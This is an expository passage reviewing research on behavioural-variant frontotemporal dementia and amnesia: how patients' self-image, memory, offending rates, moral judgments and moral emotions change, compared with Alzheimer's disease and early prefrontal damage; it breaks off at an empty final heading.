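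Rankin and colleagues' explanation, that the patients had stopped updating their picture of themselves, seems largely right, but flattery could produce a similar result. Most patients had been more sociable and confident before they fell ill, so anyone who described himself too generously would seem to be describing his former self. The ratings for warmth and coldness suggest some flattery, because on average the patients described themselves as warmer and less cold than their relatives said they had ever been. But their self-ratings for aloofness, submissiveness and outgoingness were within three points of their relatives' ratings of their former selves, and flattery alone is unlikely to have come so close on all three. The numbers are only rough, because there were only 12 patients, they varied a great deal, and their relatives had to remember what they were like years earlier.

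A later study, *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, found the same lack of insight by directly asking fifteen people with bvFTD and their relatives how much the patient's behaviour had changed. The relatives' median score for increased apathy was 38, and the patients' was 1. For disinhibition, or loss of restraint, the medians were 19 and 0.

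Memory loss does not explain whose self-description stayed up to date. People with early Alzheimer's disease, which is known for impairing memory, were right about their own coldness and out of date mainly about their submissiveness and outgoingness. K.C. remembered no events, yet he described his current personality rather than his earlier one. People with bvFTD, which typically begins with changes in behaviour rather than memory, were wrong about nearly everything the researchers measured.

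People may need to feel that their own behaviour matters before they update their view of their own character. Rankin and colleagues speculate along these lines, noting that bvFTD damages regions that judge the personal and emotional importance of information and regions that monitor errors, and that early Alzheimer's disease damages them much less. On this view, a husband with bvFTD may remember that his wife cried at dinner but never conclude that he has become unkind.

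### Growing up with little episodic memory

Developmental amnesia, which results from hippocampal damage early in life, is the closest thing to a test of whether a child can acquire values with little episodic memory. We can't learn this from people who lost their memory as adults.

Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues described three people with early hippocampal damage in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (1997). The best known is Jon, who was born very prematurely and whose hippocampi are about half the normal size. None of the three could reliably remember appointments or say what they had done that day, but they went to mainstream schools, learned to read and write, and acquired factual knowledge in the normal range. Moral rules are partly facts, so a child with this kind of amnesia can presumably learn that stealing is wrong.

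The best evidence on whether such a child also comes to care about the rule comes from H.C. and her close relationships. Rabin, Braverman and colleagues also tested how well she understood other people's thoughts and feelings. In *Theory of mind development can withstand compromised episodic memory development* (2012), they reported that this understanding can develop despite impaired episodic memory. Understanding what others feel is a large part of learning to be considerate, although a person can understand others without caring about them, as a swindler does.

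Early damage to the prefrontal cortex seems to be much worse for moral development. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Neither had memory loss like Jon's or H.C.'s.

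The comparison is suggestive, but it is between two people whom researchers noticed for their bad behaviour and a few they noticed for their poor memory. Jon and H.C. may also have milder amnesia than people with dense amnesia. Families can also repeat a lesson as often as necessary. A child who forgets being told off for snatching a toy may still learn to share if a parent corrects her every time, much as Boswell learned whom to approach.

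Researchers have tested Jon's and H.C.'s memory in great detail, but have hardly measured their moral concern or conduct. Friendships, a cheerful manner and attitudes to the future are only indirect evidence of these. Researchers could give the experiments on sharing money and making an effort for others to a dozen people with developmental amnesia, and ask their teachers and siblings how they behave. The results would be better evidence about how values form than any of the cases above.

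## How do people with frontotemporal dementia change, and how much do they remember?

Anderson's two patients suffered their brain damage in infancy, so they may never have acquired ordinary moral concern. People with bvFTD usually grow up with it and begin to lose it in middle age.

Harriet Holliday organised events for a winery in California's Napa Valley, and her husband, Kevin Horowitz, remembered her as flamboyant and nurturing. According to Scientific American's *When Character Crumbles*, she "started turning mean" at 49. She became touchy and sarcastic, alienated her friends and soon lost her job. She went out to dinner in a stylish dress and house slippers, and flirted with and tickled young men she didn't know. The couple wondered whether menopause or depression was the cause. In 2008 Horowitz found that she had run up $74,000 on credit cards and realised something was seriously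 wrong. She was diagnosed with frontotemporal dementia a year later.

By age 55 she was taking antidepressants and was no longer irritable, but she had become apathetic. At a funeral she didn't see what the fuss was about. Her husband had to lay out her clothes every morning. She still scored in the normal range on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of orientation, memory and other abilities, but did badly on tests of problem solving.

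Another patient, a retired travel agent, came home with a tray of seedlings soon after his wife had blacked out. When their son told him she needed to go to hospital, he said he had to take care of the seedlings first. They had been married for 44 years, and nothing in her account suggests he had forgotten who she was.

### The illness and its diagnosis

The disease usually begins in the fifties or early sixties. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, studied 119 people in Lund, Sweden, whose frontotemporal dementia was confirmed by pathologists after death. The patients fell ill at ages from 30 to 84, with a median of 60, and half died within eight years. The group included people with forms that mainly affect language or movement, as well as people with bvFTD.

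In most patients, clumps of a protein build up inside neurons. The protein is usually either tau, which also forms clumps in Alzheimer's disease, or TDP-43, which does so in motor neurone disease. Some people inherit a mutation that causes the illness.

The neurologist William Seeley examined the brains of people who had died with frontotemporal dementia and found that in its early stages the disease selectively destroys von Economo neurons. These unusually large, spindle-shaped neurons lie in the front of the insula and in the anterior cingulate cortex, two of the regions that shrink early in bvFTD. Seeley believes these regions form a network that picks out what matters most at a given moment from bodily sensations, social cues and emotions. If he is right, a patient could see his wife's distress and not register it as important.

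Doctors grade the diagnosis by how certain they are, as Macchitella, Tosi and colleagues (2023), in *Genuine Memory Deficits as Assessed by the Free and Cued Selective Reminding*, explain. "Possible" bvFTD rests on symptoms alone. "Probable" bvFTD also requires a decline in everyday functioning and a brain scan that fits. "Definite" bvFTD requires a known mutation or evidence from brain tissue. Under the criteria that neurologists have used since 2011, a patient needs three of six features for a "possible" diagnosis:

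- loss of restraint
- apathy
- loss of sympathy or empathy
- compulsive or ritualised behaviour
- changes in eating
- poor planning and similar abilities, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared

The previous criteria, from 1998, required all five core features. According to Poos, Jiskoot and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic Review of Memory Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, those criteria identified only 53% of cases, compared with 86% for the newer criteria. Even so, about half of the patients at the San Francisco specialist clinic where doctors diagnosed Holliday had first received another diagnosis, most often Alzheimer's disease, depression or bipolar disorder.

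### Lost concern and new convictions

Holliday and the travel agent seem to have lost some of their concern for other people without taking up any new ideal. Bruce Miller, the neurologist who directed the San Francisco clinic, had noticed that other patients changed their political or religious beliefs. In *Neuroanatomy of the self* (2001), he and his colleagues examined how often this happened. A social psychologist searched the records of 72 consecutive patients with frontotemporal dementia for dramatic changes in political, social or religious values, and found them in seven patients, about one in ten.

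In six of the seven patients whose values had changed dramatically, the worst damage was in the frontal lobe of the non-dominant side of the brain, which is the right side in most people. In the seventh, it was in the right temporal lobe. Only one of the other 65 patients had the worst damage in the right frontal lobe. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on very few people and on one reader's judgment of what counted as dramatic, and it leaves out any change that nobody had written down.

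The American Academy of Neurology's *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001) describes two patients, both of whom became less restrained. An estate agent who had worn designer clothes and enjoyed French restaurants began wearing cheap clothes and gaudy beads, eating fast food, and asking strangers what their clothes had cost. A 40-year-old businessman had been critical, self-reliant and quick to recognise his own mistakes. He sold his business, and several employers then dismissed him for irresponsible behaviour, but he blamed them. At home he changed from tight-fisted and short-tempered to relaxed and easy-going. He had held puritanical views about sex, but he became tolerant and experimental, and urged his children to follow his example.

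Some of these changes are for the better, since many families would welcome a father who had stopped being mean and bad-tempered. It is hard to tell whether the businessman had adopted a new value or lost an old one. A man who no longer feels disgust or shame about sex will seem tolerant even if he has never thought about tolerance. But the businessman recommended his outlook to his children, which suggests some conviction. The estate agent's new tastes in food and clothes are weaker evidence of a change in values.

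*Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* describes two later patients with frontotemporal dementia who are clearer examples of new values. One built a complex set of values around positivity and the features of pigs. The other developed compulsive behaviour with themes of positivity and spirituality. The person who admired pigs had lost tissue mainly in the left temporal lobe, so Miller's finding about the right frontal lobe can't fully explain new beliefs. Both patients held their beliefs so rigidly that these may have been closer to compulsions than to values in Jaworska's sense. Her test would be whether they thought it would be a mistake to stop caring about these things, or merely couldn't stop.

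Losing concern is much more common than adopting new values. Loss of empathy is common enough in bvFTD to be one of the six diagnostic features. Katherine Rankin and Marc Sollberger asked the carers of 214 people with various degenerative brain diseases to rate the patients on 64 adjectives, such as "shy" and "iron-hearted". Compared with healthy older people, those with frontotemporal dementia had become less assertive and less outgoing, and those with Alzheimer's disease had changed in the same way, but less. Only those with frontotemporal dementia had become less warm. This loss of warmth was associated with shrinkage on the right side of the brain, in parts of the temporal lobe, the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the amygdala.

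Liljegren and colleagues in Lund found that 75% of people with frontotemporal dementia had behaved in ways that broke social conventions or were out of keeping with their former personality, compared with 56% of those with Alzheimer's disease. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people's conduct changes, because they include acts such as urinating in a nursing home's living room, which was more common in Alzheimer's disease and probably came from confusion and incontinence. Miller's figure of one in ten is not directly comparable, because he counted only dramatic changes, but the gap between one in ten and three in four is too large for these differences in what was counted to explain fully.

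### Theft, assault and other offences

In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the notes of 2,397 patients at the San Francisco clinic for words such as "shoplifting", "trespass" and "police". They counted behaviour that began during the illness and either broke the law or breached decorum in ways that could have led to legal trouble. Of 171 people with bvFTD, 64 (37.4%) had behaved in this way, compared with 42 of 545 people with Alzheimer's disease (7.7%). Such behaviour was the first sign of the illness in 14% of the people with bvFTD and 2% of those with Alzheimer's disease.

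Theft was recorded in the notes of 14.6% of people with bvFTD and 0.7% of people with Alzheimer's disease, one of the largest differences between the two groups. Sexual advances (8.2% against 0.4%) and trespassing (7.0% against 0.4%) were also much more common in bvFTD.

The offences also differed in kind. One woman with Alzheimer's disease left a shop with a pie she had not paid for. She had returned a pie a few weeks before, and the shop had told her she could exchange it another day. She had probably become muddled about this arrangement, which could happen to someone with amnesia. A woman with bvFTD visited the same private property every day, although she knew the owner would prosecute her. She also enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce on the road. Her behaviour is harder to explain by forgetting.

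The evidence about assault is less clear. In San Francisco, 6.4% of people with bvFTD had been violent towards others, compared with 2.0% of those with Alzheimer's disease, but about half of the violence in bvFTD was verbal. Liljegren's doctoral thesis, which also covers the patients in Lund, concludes that physical aggression is more frequent in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. The Lund records ran until the patients died, so they would include the late stages of Alzheimer's disease, when a confused person may hit out at a nurse who is trying to wash them. These findings do not support the claim that people with bvFTD are generally more violent.

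Other researchers have found very different rates of offending, depending largely on their sources. Diehl-Schmid, Perneczky and colleagues (2013), in *Guilty by suspicion?*, interviewed carers specifically about theft, damage to property, housebreaking, assault and indecent behaviour. Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, checked everyone in Finland diagnosed with certain kinds of dementia against the national police register for the four years before and the four years after diagnosis.

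| Study | Source of information | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl-Schmid and colleagues | Interviews with carers, Germany | 54% (bvFTD only) | 12% |
| Liljegren and colleagues | Medical records until death, Lund | 42% (all forms) | 15% |
| Liljegren and colleagues | Clinic notes, San Francisco | 37% (bvFTD only) | 8% |
| Ginters and colleagues | Police register, Finland | 15% (all forms) | 6% |

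Offending was more common in frontotemporal dementia whichever method was used. Carers may tell an interviewer about things they would not volunteer in a clinic, and shops and neighbours often don't call the police. The Finnish gap is also smaller than it looks, because the people with frontotemporal dementia were about nine years younger on average and more of them were men. Younger people and men are more likely to have a police record, whether or not they have dementia.

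Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies and estimated that the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times as high in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia as in Alzheimer's disease. They stress that most of the offences were minor and that researchers' definitions of criminal behaviour ranged from public urination to homicide. Alzforum's *When Frontotemporal Dementia Leads to Crime* reports a more serious case, in which a teacher with probable frontotemporal dementia bought a gun at 59 and shot her neighbour in the shoulder.

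Of the 160 people with frontotemporal dementia in Finland who had a police record in those eight years, 116 had offended only before their diagnosis and 22 only after it. Ginters and colleagues suggest that offending fell because the illness had progressed, many patients had entered care, and some had lost their driving licences or guns. The fall is therefore poor evidence that patients' characters recovered.

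### How much they remember

Spared memory has long been part of the definition of bvFTD. The 1998 criteria ruled out people with early, severe amnesia, and the 2011 criteria still count relatively spared memory in favour of the diagnosis. This makes the usual claim that bvFTD spares memory partly circular. If doctors tend to send forgetful patients to the Alzheimer's clinic, the people in bvFTD studies will have fairly good memories whatever the disease does to memory.

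Some earlier studies also included people who may not have had a degenerative disease at all. Neurologists use the term "phenocopies" for patients who behave as if they had bvFTD but do not get worse over the years. *How preserved is episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia?* (Hornberger, Piguet and colleagues, 2010) compared 50 patients who had declined with 39 who had stayed stable, 64 people with Alzheimer's disease and 64 healthy people. The patients who had declined did about as badly on most memory tests as people with early Alzheimer's disease. Ten of them later turned out to have the expected changes in their brain tissue, and their results agreed with the rest. The stable patients remembered much better. *Neural correlates of episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Pennington, Hodges and Hornberger, 2011) concluded that including phenocopies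 probably explains why earlier results had varied so much.

Patients with progressive bvFTD were still normally oriented, meaning that they knew such things as the date and where they were, while people with Alzheimer's disease were losing this ability. This may be why their memory seems better at home than on tests, because a family will not suspect amnesia in someone who knows what day it is and can find his way back from the shops.

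Later work suggests that Hornberger's team found an unusually severe loss. Poos and colleagues combined 20 studies that compared bvFTD with Alzheimer's disease. On average, people with bvFTD scored 0.85 of a standard deviation higher on memory tests than people with Alzheimer's. Across 16 studies, they scored 1.10 standard deviations lower than healthy people, which puts them roughly halfway between the two groups. The scores of the two patient groups overlapped by 37% to 62%, depending on the test, so a doctor often can't tell from a memory score alone which disease someone has.

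A poor score might still reflect disorganised searching rather than a missing memory. People with frontal damage often struggle to search their memories, and a hint may help them remember. The test that Macchitella and colleagues reviewed separates these problems. The examiner gives the person 16 words to learn, each with a category as a hint, such as "bird" for "heron". Later the person recalls as many words as possible unaided, and then the examiner gives the hints for the missing ones. The hints should bring back words that the person stored but couldn't find, and do little for words that the person never stored.

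When recalling words after a delay, people with bvFTD scored 2.19 standard deviations below healthy people if they had no hints and 1.25 below if they did. Hints helped a good deal, so part of the problem was finding the words in memory. But the remaining gap is large, which suggests that many patients had failed to store or keep the words. People with Alzheimer's disease scored about one standard deviation lower than people with bvFTD. The results probably understate the memory loss in bvFTD, because most of the studies used diagnostic criteria that discourage doctors from including patients with severe amnesia.

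These averages combine two different groups. Macchitella and colleagues report that about half of people with bvFTD have severe memory loss, with damage in the inner temporal lobes, while the rest do much better. *Can cognitive assessment really discriminate early stages of Alzheimer's* found memory problems in a third to a half of patients at their first assessment, depending on the measure. *Looking beneath the surface* gives a figure of only 10%, but this is the share of patients with confirmed disease who had amnesia at their first clinical evaluation. Doctors probably missed, or did not call amnesia, many of the losses that formal tests detect. A third to a half is therefore the better estimate for measurable memory loss early in the illness. Even "severe" loss in this research means scores like those of people with Alzheimer's disease, rather than the almost total loss of H.M. or K.C.

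The memory loss also goes beyond word lists. According to *Looking beneath the surface*, people with bvFTD may have trouble remembering events from before the illness as well as new ones, and shrinkage of the hippocampus is associated with difficulty imagining future events and picturing scenes. McCormick's patients, who refused to sacrifice one person to save several, may have had the same difficulty with scenes. Damage to the hippocampus may therefore be part of the reason when someone with bvFTD answers a moral dilemma oddly.

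As a group, people with bvFTD don't have intact memories, so these findings rule out a simple double dissociation between memory and character. A patient who is both cold and forgetful is poor evidence that character can fail without memory loss. The argument has to rest on individual patients whose memory test results are normal or nearly normal. Miller's seven patients had relatively normal memory and language, although their values had changed dramatically. Holliday's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Mini-Mental State Examination asks people to remember only three words for a few minutes.

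The comparison with Alzheimer's disease is stronger evidence, because it covers hundreds of patients. People with Alzheimer's disease remember less on average than people with bvFTD, but they steal much less often and carers rate them as warmer. If the loss of episodic memory caused the loss of concern, people with Alzheimer's disease should steal more and be rated as colder. Age explains some of the gap in offending, but it is unlikely to explain why the rate of theft is twenty times as high in bvFTD.

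A more direct test would compare bvFTD patients who have severe memory loss with those whose memory is near normal. Researchers could match the two groups for length of illness and loss of frontal tissue, then ask relatives the same questions about each patient's empathy, honesty and tact. Similar answers for both groups would be good evidence that the change in character does not depend on memory loss. If the patients with severe memory loss had changed much more, memory loss might contribute to the change, or their disease might have spread further.

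## Does frontotemporal dementia remove moral knowledge, moral feeling or self-control?

Suppose a woman with bvFTD walks out of a shop with a scarf she hasn't paid for. She may no longer know that stealing is wrong, or she may know it and not care. Or she may know it and care, but be unable to resist the scarf. The theft would look the same in each case, but her behaviour afterwards might differ. If she had lost the knowledge, she would be puzzled when the shop called the police. If she had lost the feeling, she might agree that people shouldn't steal and get on with her day. If she had lost only her self-control, she would probably be ashamed, and might ask her husband to keep her out of shops.

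### Do patients still know what is wrong?

The best-known test of moral knowledge in this disease is the 2005 study by Mendez and colleagues. They compared 26 people with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. Participants filled in the Moral Behavior Inventory, in which people rate acts on a four-point scale from "not wrong" to "severely wrong" (described in the review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*). All three groups still knew the moral norms.

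The participants also considered two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version they could flip a switch to send it towards one person instead, and in the other they would have to push someone in front of it. People with frontotemporal dementia judged the switch normally but had trouble judging the push, which usually provokes a quick emotional reaction. The people with Alzheimer's disease judged both much as healthy people did, so a general decline in thinking is unlikely to explain the difference.

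Mendez's team also interviewed 16 patients about their own misconduct. All 16 could describe the possible consequences of their actions, but 12 were not very concerned, and nine played down the harm.

Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, reached a different conclusion. They tested 19 healthy people and 19 patients with bvFTD, semantic dementia (a related disease that destroys knowledge of what words and things mean) or features of both. In one task, participants chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, for example whether "courage" or "controlled" was closer to "adventurous". In another, they chose the likelier consequence of an action. Ignoring an employer's requests, for instance, is more likely to lower someone's standard of living than to get them violently attacked.

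Sixteen of the 19 patients scored below the normal range on social words, ten on short-term consequences and nine on long-term ones. Only one did badly on a matching task with abstract drawings, so the patients could handle the format. Some had clearly lost more of one kind of knowledge than another, since six did much worse on social words than on long-term consequences and one showed the reverse. Among the 15 patients with brain scans, those who had lost relatively more tissue at the very front of the frontal lobes did worse on long-term consequences, and those who had lost relatively more in the right anterior temporal lobe did worse on social words.

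Zahn and colleagues conclude that patients with frontotemporal dementia often behave inappropriately because they no longer know what appropriate behaviour is, not because they fail to suppress an urge. They therefore can't be expected to behave appropriately. Someone who can't foresee losing his job will look impulsive even if his self-control is intact.

The two teams may both be right, because their tests measured different things. Zahn's team suggests that Mendez's inventory tested rules people had learned so well that they could repeat them without thinking through the consequences. Most adults know that running a red light is wrong, for example, but they have to think about what could happen to decide how bad it is at two in the morning on an empty road. Another group found that patients were more willing than healthy people to accept violations described in this kind of detail.

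But Zahn's results are weaker evidence about bvFTD than they look. Only six of the patients had bvFTD without features of another variant. Every patient who took a picture-naming test did badly on it, and 12 of the 19 also struggled with words about animals. Someone who has forgotten what "adventurous" means will fail the test of social words whether or not she cares about other people. The test of long-term consequences is less affected by this problem, since scores on it were not related to general knowledge of word meanings. However, the team's examples concern consequences for the person who acts, and a patient who is bad at predicting that she will end up poor could still know that it is wrong to steal.

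A person can also know a moral rule but misapply it. Suppose one man tries to poison a colleague's coffee but puts in sugar by mistake, while another puts in poison thinking it is sugar. Most people blame the first man more, although only the second caused harm. According to Capitani and colleagues, Sandra Baez's team found that people with bvFTD were more lenient than healthy people towards attempted harm and harsher towards accidents. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex from other causes were also too lenient towards failed attempts, but they blamed accidents less than people with bvFTD did. The patients with bvFTD evidently knew that harm was bad, but they gave too much weight to the outcome and too little to the person's intention.

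### What patients feel about doing harm

Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, used a Dutch translation of the 50 stories that Koenigs's team had given to people with vmPFC damage. Their 13 patients with bvFTD differed from 19 healthy people only on the easy personal stories, such as one about whether to leave a bleeding hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. The two groups answered alike on the stories with no moral question, the impersonal ones, and the hard dilemmas, such as one about whether to smother a crying baby to save a cellar full of people from soldiers.

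The researchers misleadingly counted a willingness to leave the hiker as a "utilitarian" response. A utilitarian would drive him to hospital, because his leg matters more than the upholstery. Leaving him there is callous, so this result is better evidence of lost concern than answers to the usual trolley problems.

The result is also fragile. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers tested for a change in the expected direction and did not correct for the number of comparisons. When they combined all the personal dilemmas, the groups did not differ. Six other patients had agreed to take part but were too agitated or uncooperative for the scanner, so the 13 who remained may have been calmer and more cooperative than most patients.

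Van den Stock's team also gave the participants nine tests of recognising emotion in eyes, faces and bodies. The patients who were worst at reading emotion in faces tended to give more callous answers, with a correlation of about −0.59 after adjusting for general mental decline. Adjusting for language comprehension instead made little difference. The team suggests that the patients felt less emotion, which made it harder for them to recognise a frightened face and to care about the hiker. They propose that weak emotional signals stop registering before strong ones, which would explain why the thought of smothering a baby still put the patients off. With only 13 patients, though, the correlation could also arise because the disease had damaged neighbouring regions that do different jobs.

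Brain scans suggest one reason a patient might know that someone needs help and not respond. When healthy people think about personal dilemmas, they use the default mode network, a set of regions also active when people remember their own lives or imagine someone else's point of view. Alzheimer's disease damages parts of this network, yet people with Alzheimer's answer such dilemmas normally and people with bvFTD do not. In *The salience network causally influences default mode network activity during moral reasoning*, Chiong, Wilson and colleagues (2013) looked for an explanation in the salience network, the regions that Seeley believes pick out what matters at a given moment.

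Chiong and colleagues scanned people with bvFTD and healthy people. In the patients, the default mode network was less active during personal dilemmas, and the salience network had less influence on it. The researchers propose that the salience network normally engages the default mode network when a situation matters personally. If so, a patient with bvFTD might be able to imagine how his wife feels but seldom start to do so on his own. He would still be able to give a good answer when a researcher asks him directly.

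### Shocks for money

Most dilemmas ask people to choose between extreme outcomes that they will never face. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) used smaller harms. They asked 23 people with bvFTD and 20 with Alzheimer's disease to choose, 82 times, between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The participant always got the money, but the shocks were assigned sometimes to him and sometimes to a stranger. For ethical reasons nobody received any shocks, and the participants knew this.

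From each person's choices the team estimated how much shocks counted against money, using the formula

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more (or less) the person values the option with more money and more shocks. κ measures aversion to harm, from 0 for someone who cares only about the money to 1 for someone who cares only about the shocks. Suppose the offer is $10 more for five more shocks to a stranger. For a person with a κ of 0.75, ΔV is 2.5 − 3.75 = −1.25, so she turns it down. For a person with a κ of 0.42, it is 5.8 − 2.1 = 3.7, so he accepts.

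These two imaginary people differ by about as much as the groups did. After allowing for age, sex and general mental ability, κ for harming a stranger was 0.33 lower in bvFTD than in Alzheimer's disease. Across all the patients, those who minded less about shocking a stranger also broke more rules in daily life, according to their relatives, and seemed more callous and less concerned about others. They also had a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and orbitofrontal region.

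The people with bvFTD also minded less about shocks to themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32). This suggests that they may have become less sensitive to bad outcomes in general, including other people's pain. The team cites earlier findings that people with bvFTD mind less about losing money and about bad smells.

Combining the two diagnoses probably made some of the links with everyday behaviour look stronger, since people with bvFTD both broke more rules and minded harm less. The link with callousness remained when the team analysed only the people with bvFTD. The study had no healthy comparison group, so it can't show how far either patient group was from normal.

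### How consistent is the research?

Capitani and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of moral decisions in degenerative brain diseases, 12 of which included people with bvFTD. They conclude that people with bvFTD consistently show a utilitarian bias, but the results in their own table are mixed. The table includes a 2017 study by Fong's team in which people with bvFTD were more willing than others to harm someone in person. It also includes a 2021 study by Strikwerda-Brown's team in which 26 people with bvFTD made normal choices, and a 2023 interview study by Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues, *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, in which patients' choices were about as utilitarian as healthy people's.

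| Study | People with bvFTD | Choices, compared with healthy people | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendez and colleagues | 26 | Different when they would have to push someone | Not measured separately |
| Fong's team | About 10 | More willing to harm someone in person, normal otherwise | Less bodily arousal, less conflict, less discomfort expressed |
| Van den Stock and colleagues | 13 | More callous on easy personal stories, normal on hard ones | Worse at recognising emotion in faces |
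| Strikwerda-Brown's team | 26 | Normal | 61.5% felt "extremely good" after hard choices |
| Antoniou and colleagues | 7 | Similar | More joy, less guilt |

The studies agree much more about patients' emotions than about their choices. In every study that measured emotion, the patients felt or recognised it abnormally, even when they chose the same option as everyone else. In other research in the review, Baez's team found that people with bvFTD had more trouble with moral emotions such as pity and embarrassment than people with Alzheimer's disease did. According to the Institut du Cerveau in Paris, Marc Teichmann and Carole Azuar also found a particularly marked loss of moral emotions in frontotemporal dementia.

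The review also has gaps. Capitani's team searched for papers containing the word "neurodegenerative" and a phrase such as "moral dilemma". The 17 studies do not include Chiong's, although his team scanned people with bvFTD as they considered moral dilemmas. Several of the 17 come from the same few research groups.

### Patients who speak of kindness

The interviews by Antoniou and colleagues are the main challenge to the idea that people with bvFTD stop caring about others. The team thought earlier researchers had made patients look worse than they were by asking only whether they would hurt one person to save several, when utilitarianism also requires generosity to strangers. So the team gave seven patients and seven healthy older people seven dilemmas, some about whether they would give up something of their own, such as money for HIV research or repeated donations of blood. After each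 answer, the interviewer asked how the person felt and why they had chosen that answer.

Four patients spoke of joy, ten times in total, while two healthy people spoke of it once each. One patient said he felt good that somebody else would benefit because he hadn't taken the money. Three healthy people spoke of guilt, five times in total, while only one patient did, once. When healthy people imagined letting a nephew die to save six strangers, they described feeling horrified or sick to the stomach.

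Three of the seven patients named kindness or love as the value they tried to live by, compared with one of the seven healthy people. Five patients said they would not break a rule to reach a goal, while six of the healthy people said they might. Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' utilitarian answers came from positive feeling and a wish to help, and that their knowledge of values survives.

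The interviews count against the view that patients are cold calculators, since none of the patients spoke as if other people didn't matter. They are much weaker evidence that the patients were still kind. The team acknowledges that it did not observe anyone's behaviour. The people with bvFTD in Rankin's study described themselves as warm when their relatives did not, so a patient who sincerely says he tries to be helpful may be describing how he used to be. The interviewed patients also failed to explain their answers 30 times, compared with three times for the healthy people, as one might expect if they were repeating principles they had learned long ago.

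The joy is hard to interpret too, since anyone might feel good about giving money to medical research. The lack of guilt is more revealing, because a person who chooses to let someone die normally feels bad about it, even when she is sure she chose correctly. Antoniou's team suggests that feeling less guilt may make it easier to be impartial. That may be true of a patient choosing between his nephew and six strangers in an interview, but feeling less guilt could also make it easier for him to spend his family's savings at home.

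### How much is self-control to blame?

Experiments give little support to the idea that patients with bvFTD know and care but can't stop themselves, even though loss of restraint is one of the main symptoms. Capitani and colleagues describe a study in which Gleichgerrcht's team tested 22 patients, 13 of whom said they would push a man in front of the trolley. These 13 did as well as the other nine on tests of moral knowledge and of executive function, the group of abilities that includes planning and holding back a habitual response. They were worse at telling what people felt from photographs of their eyes.

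Phan and colleagues likewise found no link between executive function and willingness to shock a stranger, although they measured executive function with a few items from a short screening test. In a study of 37 patients, Baez's team found that executive function could not explain the patients' reduced concern for others, but it did help explain their trouble taking another person's point of view.

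However, these studies are a poor test of self-control, because answering a question about a trolley involves no impulse to resist. Real conduct is more informative, and some of it looks planned. The woman with bvFTD who went to the same private property every day, knowing that the owner would prosecute her, had many hours between visits to reconsider.

Phan's results suggest that lost concern may explain some behaviour and poor control may explain other behaviour. Patients who minded less about harming a stranger broke more rules but were no more aggressive. The team suggests that aggression may come from strong negative emotions that patients can't regulate. A patient who shouts at his daughter may therefore have a different problem from one who steals from her purse, and one person could have both.

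### Damage in infancy and damage in adulthood

If patients keep moral rules but lose moral feeling, the damaged regions probably don't store the rules. We can check this by comparing people who were injured in these regions at different ages. E.V.R., the accountant whose life fell apart after he had frontal lobe surgery as an adult, still did well on a test about the consequences of social behaviour. Anderson's two patients, who suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old, never learned to reason normally about right and wrong.

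One of those two patients had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months of age. He recovered well, reached the usual milestones, and had only mild trouble with behaviour and other children in his first years at school. By the age of nine he lacked motivation and spent little time with others. Greene and Haidt (2002) add that, as adults, both patients neglected their own children and were at times physically aggressive. Both did reasonably well on intelligence tests. But Anderson and colleagues found that the two patients, unlike people injured as adults, had defective social and moral reasoning. They approached moral dilemmas mainly in terms of what would happen to themselves.

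The simplest explanation is that the prefrontal cortex helps people to learn moral rules, which they then store largely elsewhere. Both patients had weak bodily reactions to the prospect of punishment. A child normally feels bad when her mother is upset with her, and that feeling may help to teach her what not to do. A child without it can be rebuked repeatedly and learn little. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* similarly suggests that the vmPFC helps to link situations with their emotional tone, and that people injured later in life can rely on experience from before the injury.

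The vmPFC must help people both learn how to behave and act on what they have learned. If it only helped with learning, adults could lose it and remain as considerate as before, as a trained pianist can still play without her teacher. But E.V.R. lost his tact and his friends after his vmPFC was damaged in adulthood.

This evidence comes from very few people. Early damage can also disturb the development of other areas that depend on the vmPFC, so the two patients' poor reasoning may reflect more than the tissue they lost. But some later work supports the difference between early and late damage. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* reports that people with vmPFC damage made more self-serving judgments than others. One of them, injured early in childhood, said it would be fine to lie on a CV or to harm an annoying boss.

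The same reasoning may help reconcile Mendez with Zahn. People with bvFTD fall ill after decades of ordinary moral learning, so at first they should resemble E.V.R. and know the rules. But their damage spreads, unlike the damage from his operation, and it often reaches the anterior temporal lobes, where Zahn's team thinks people store social concepts. A patient might therefore stop caring before they stop understanding. Nobody has shown this directly, because the studies in Capitani's review tested each patient at only one stage of the illness.

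### A man who knew it was illegal

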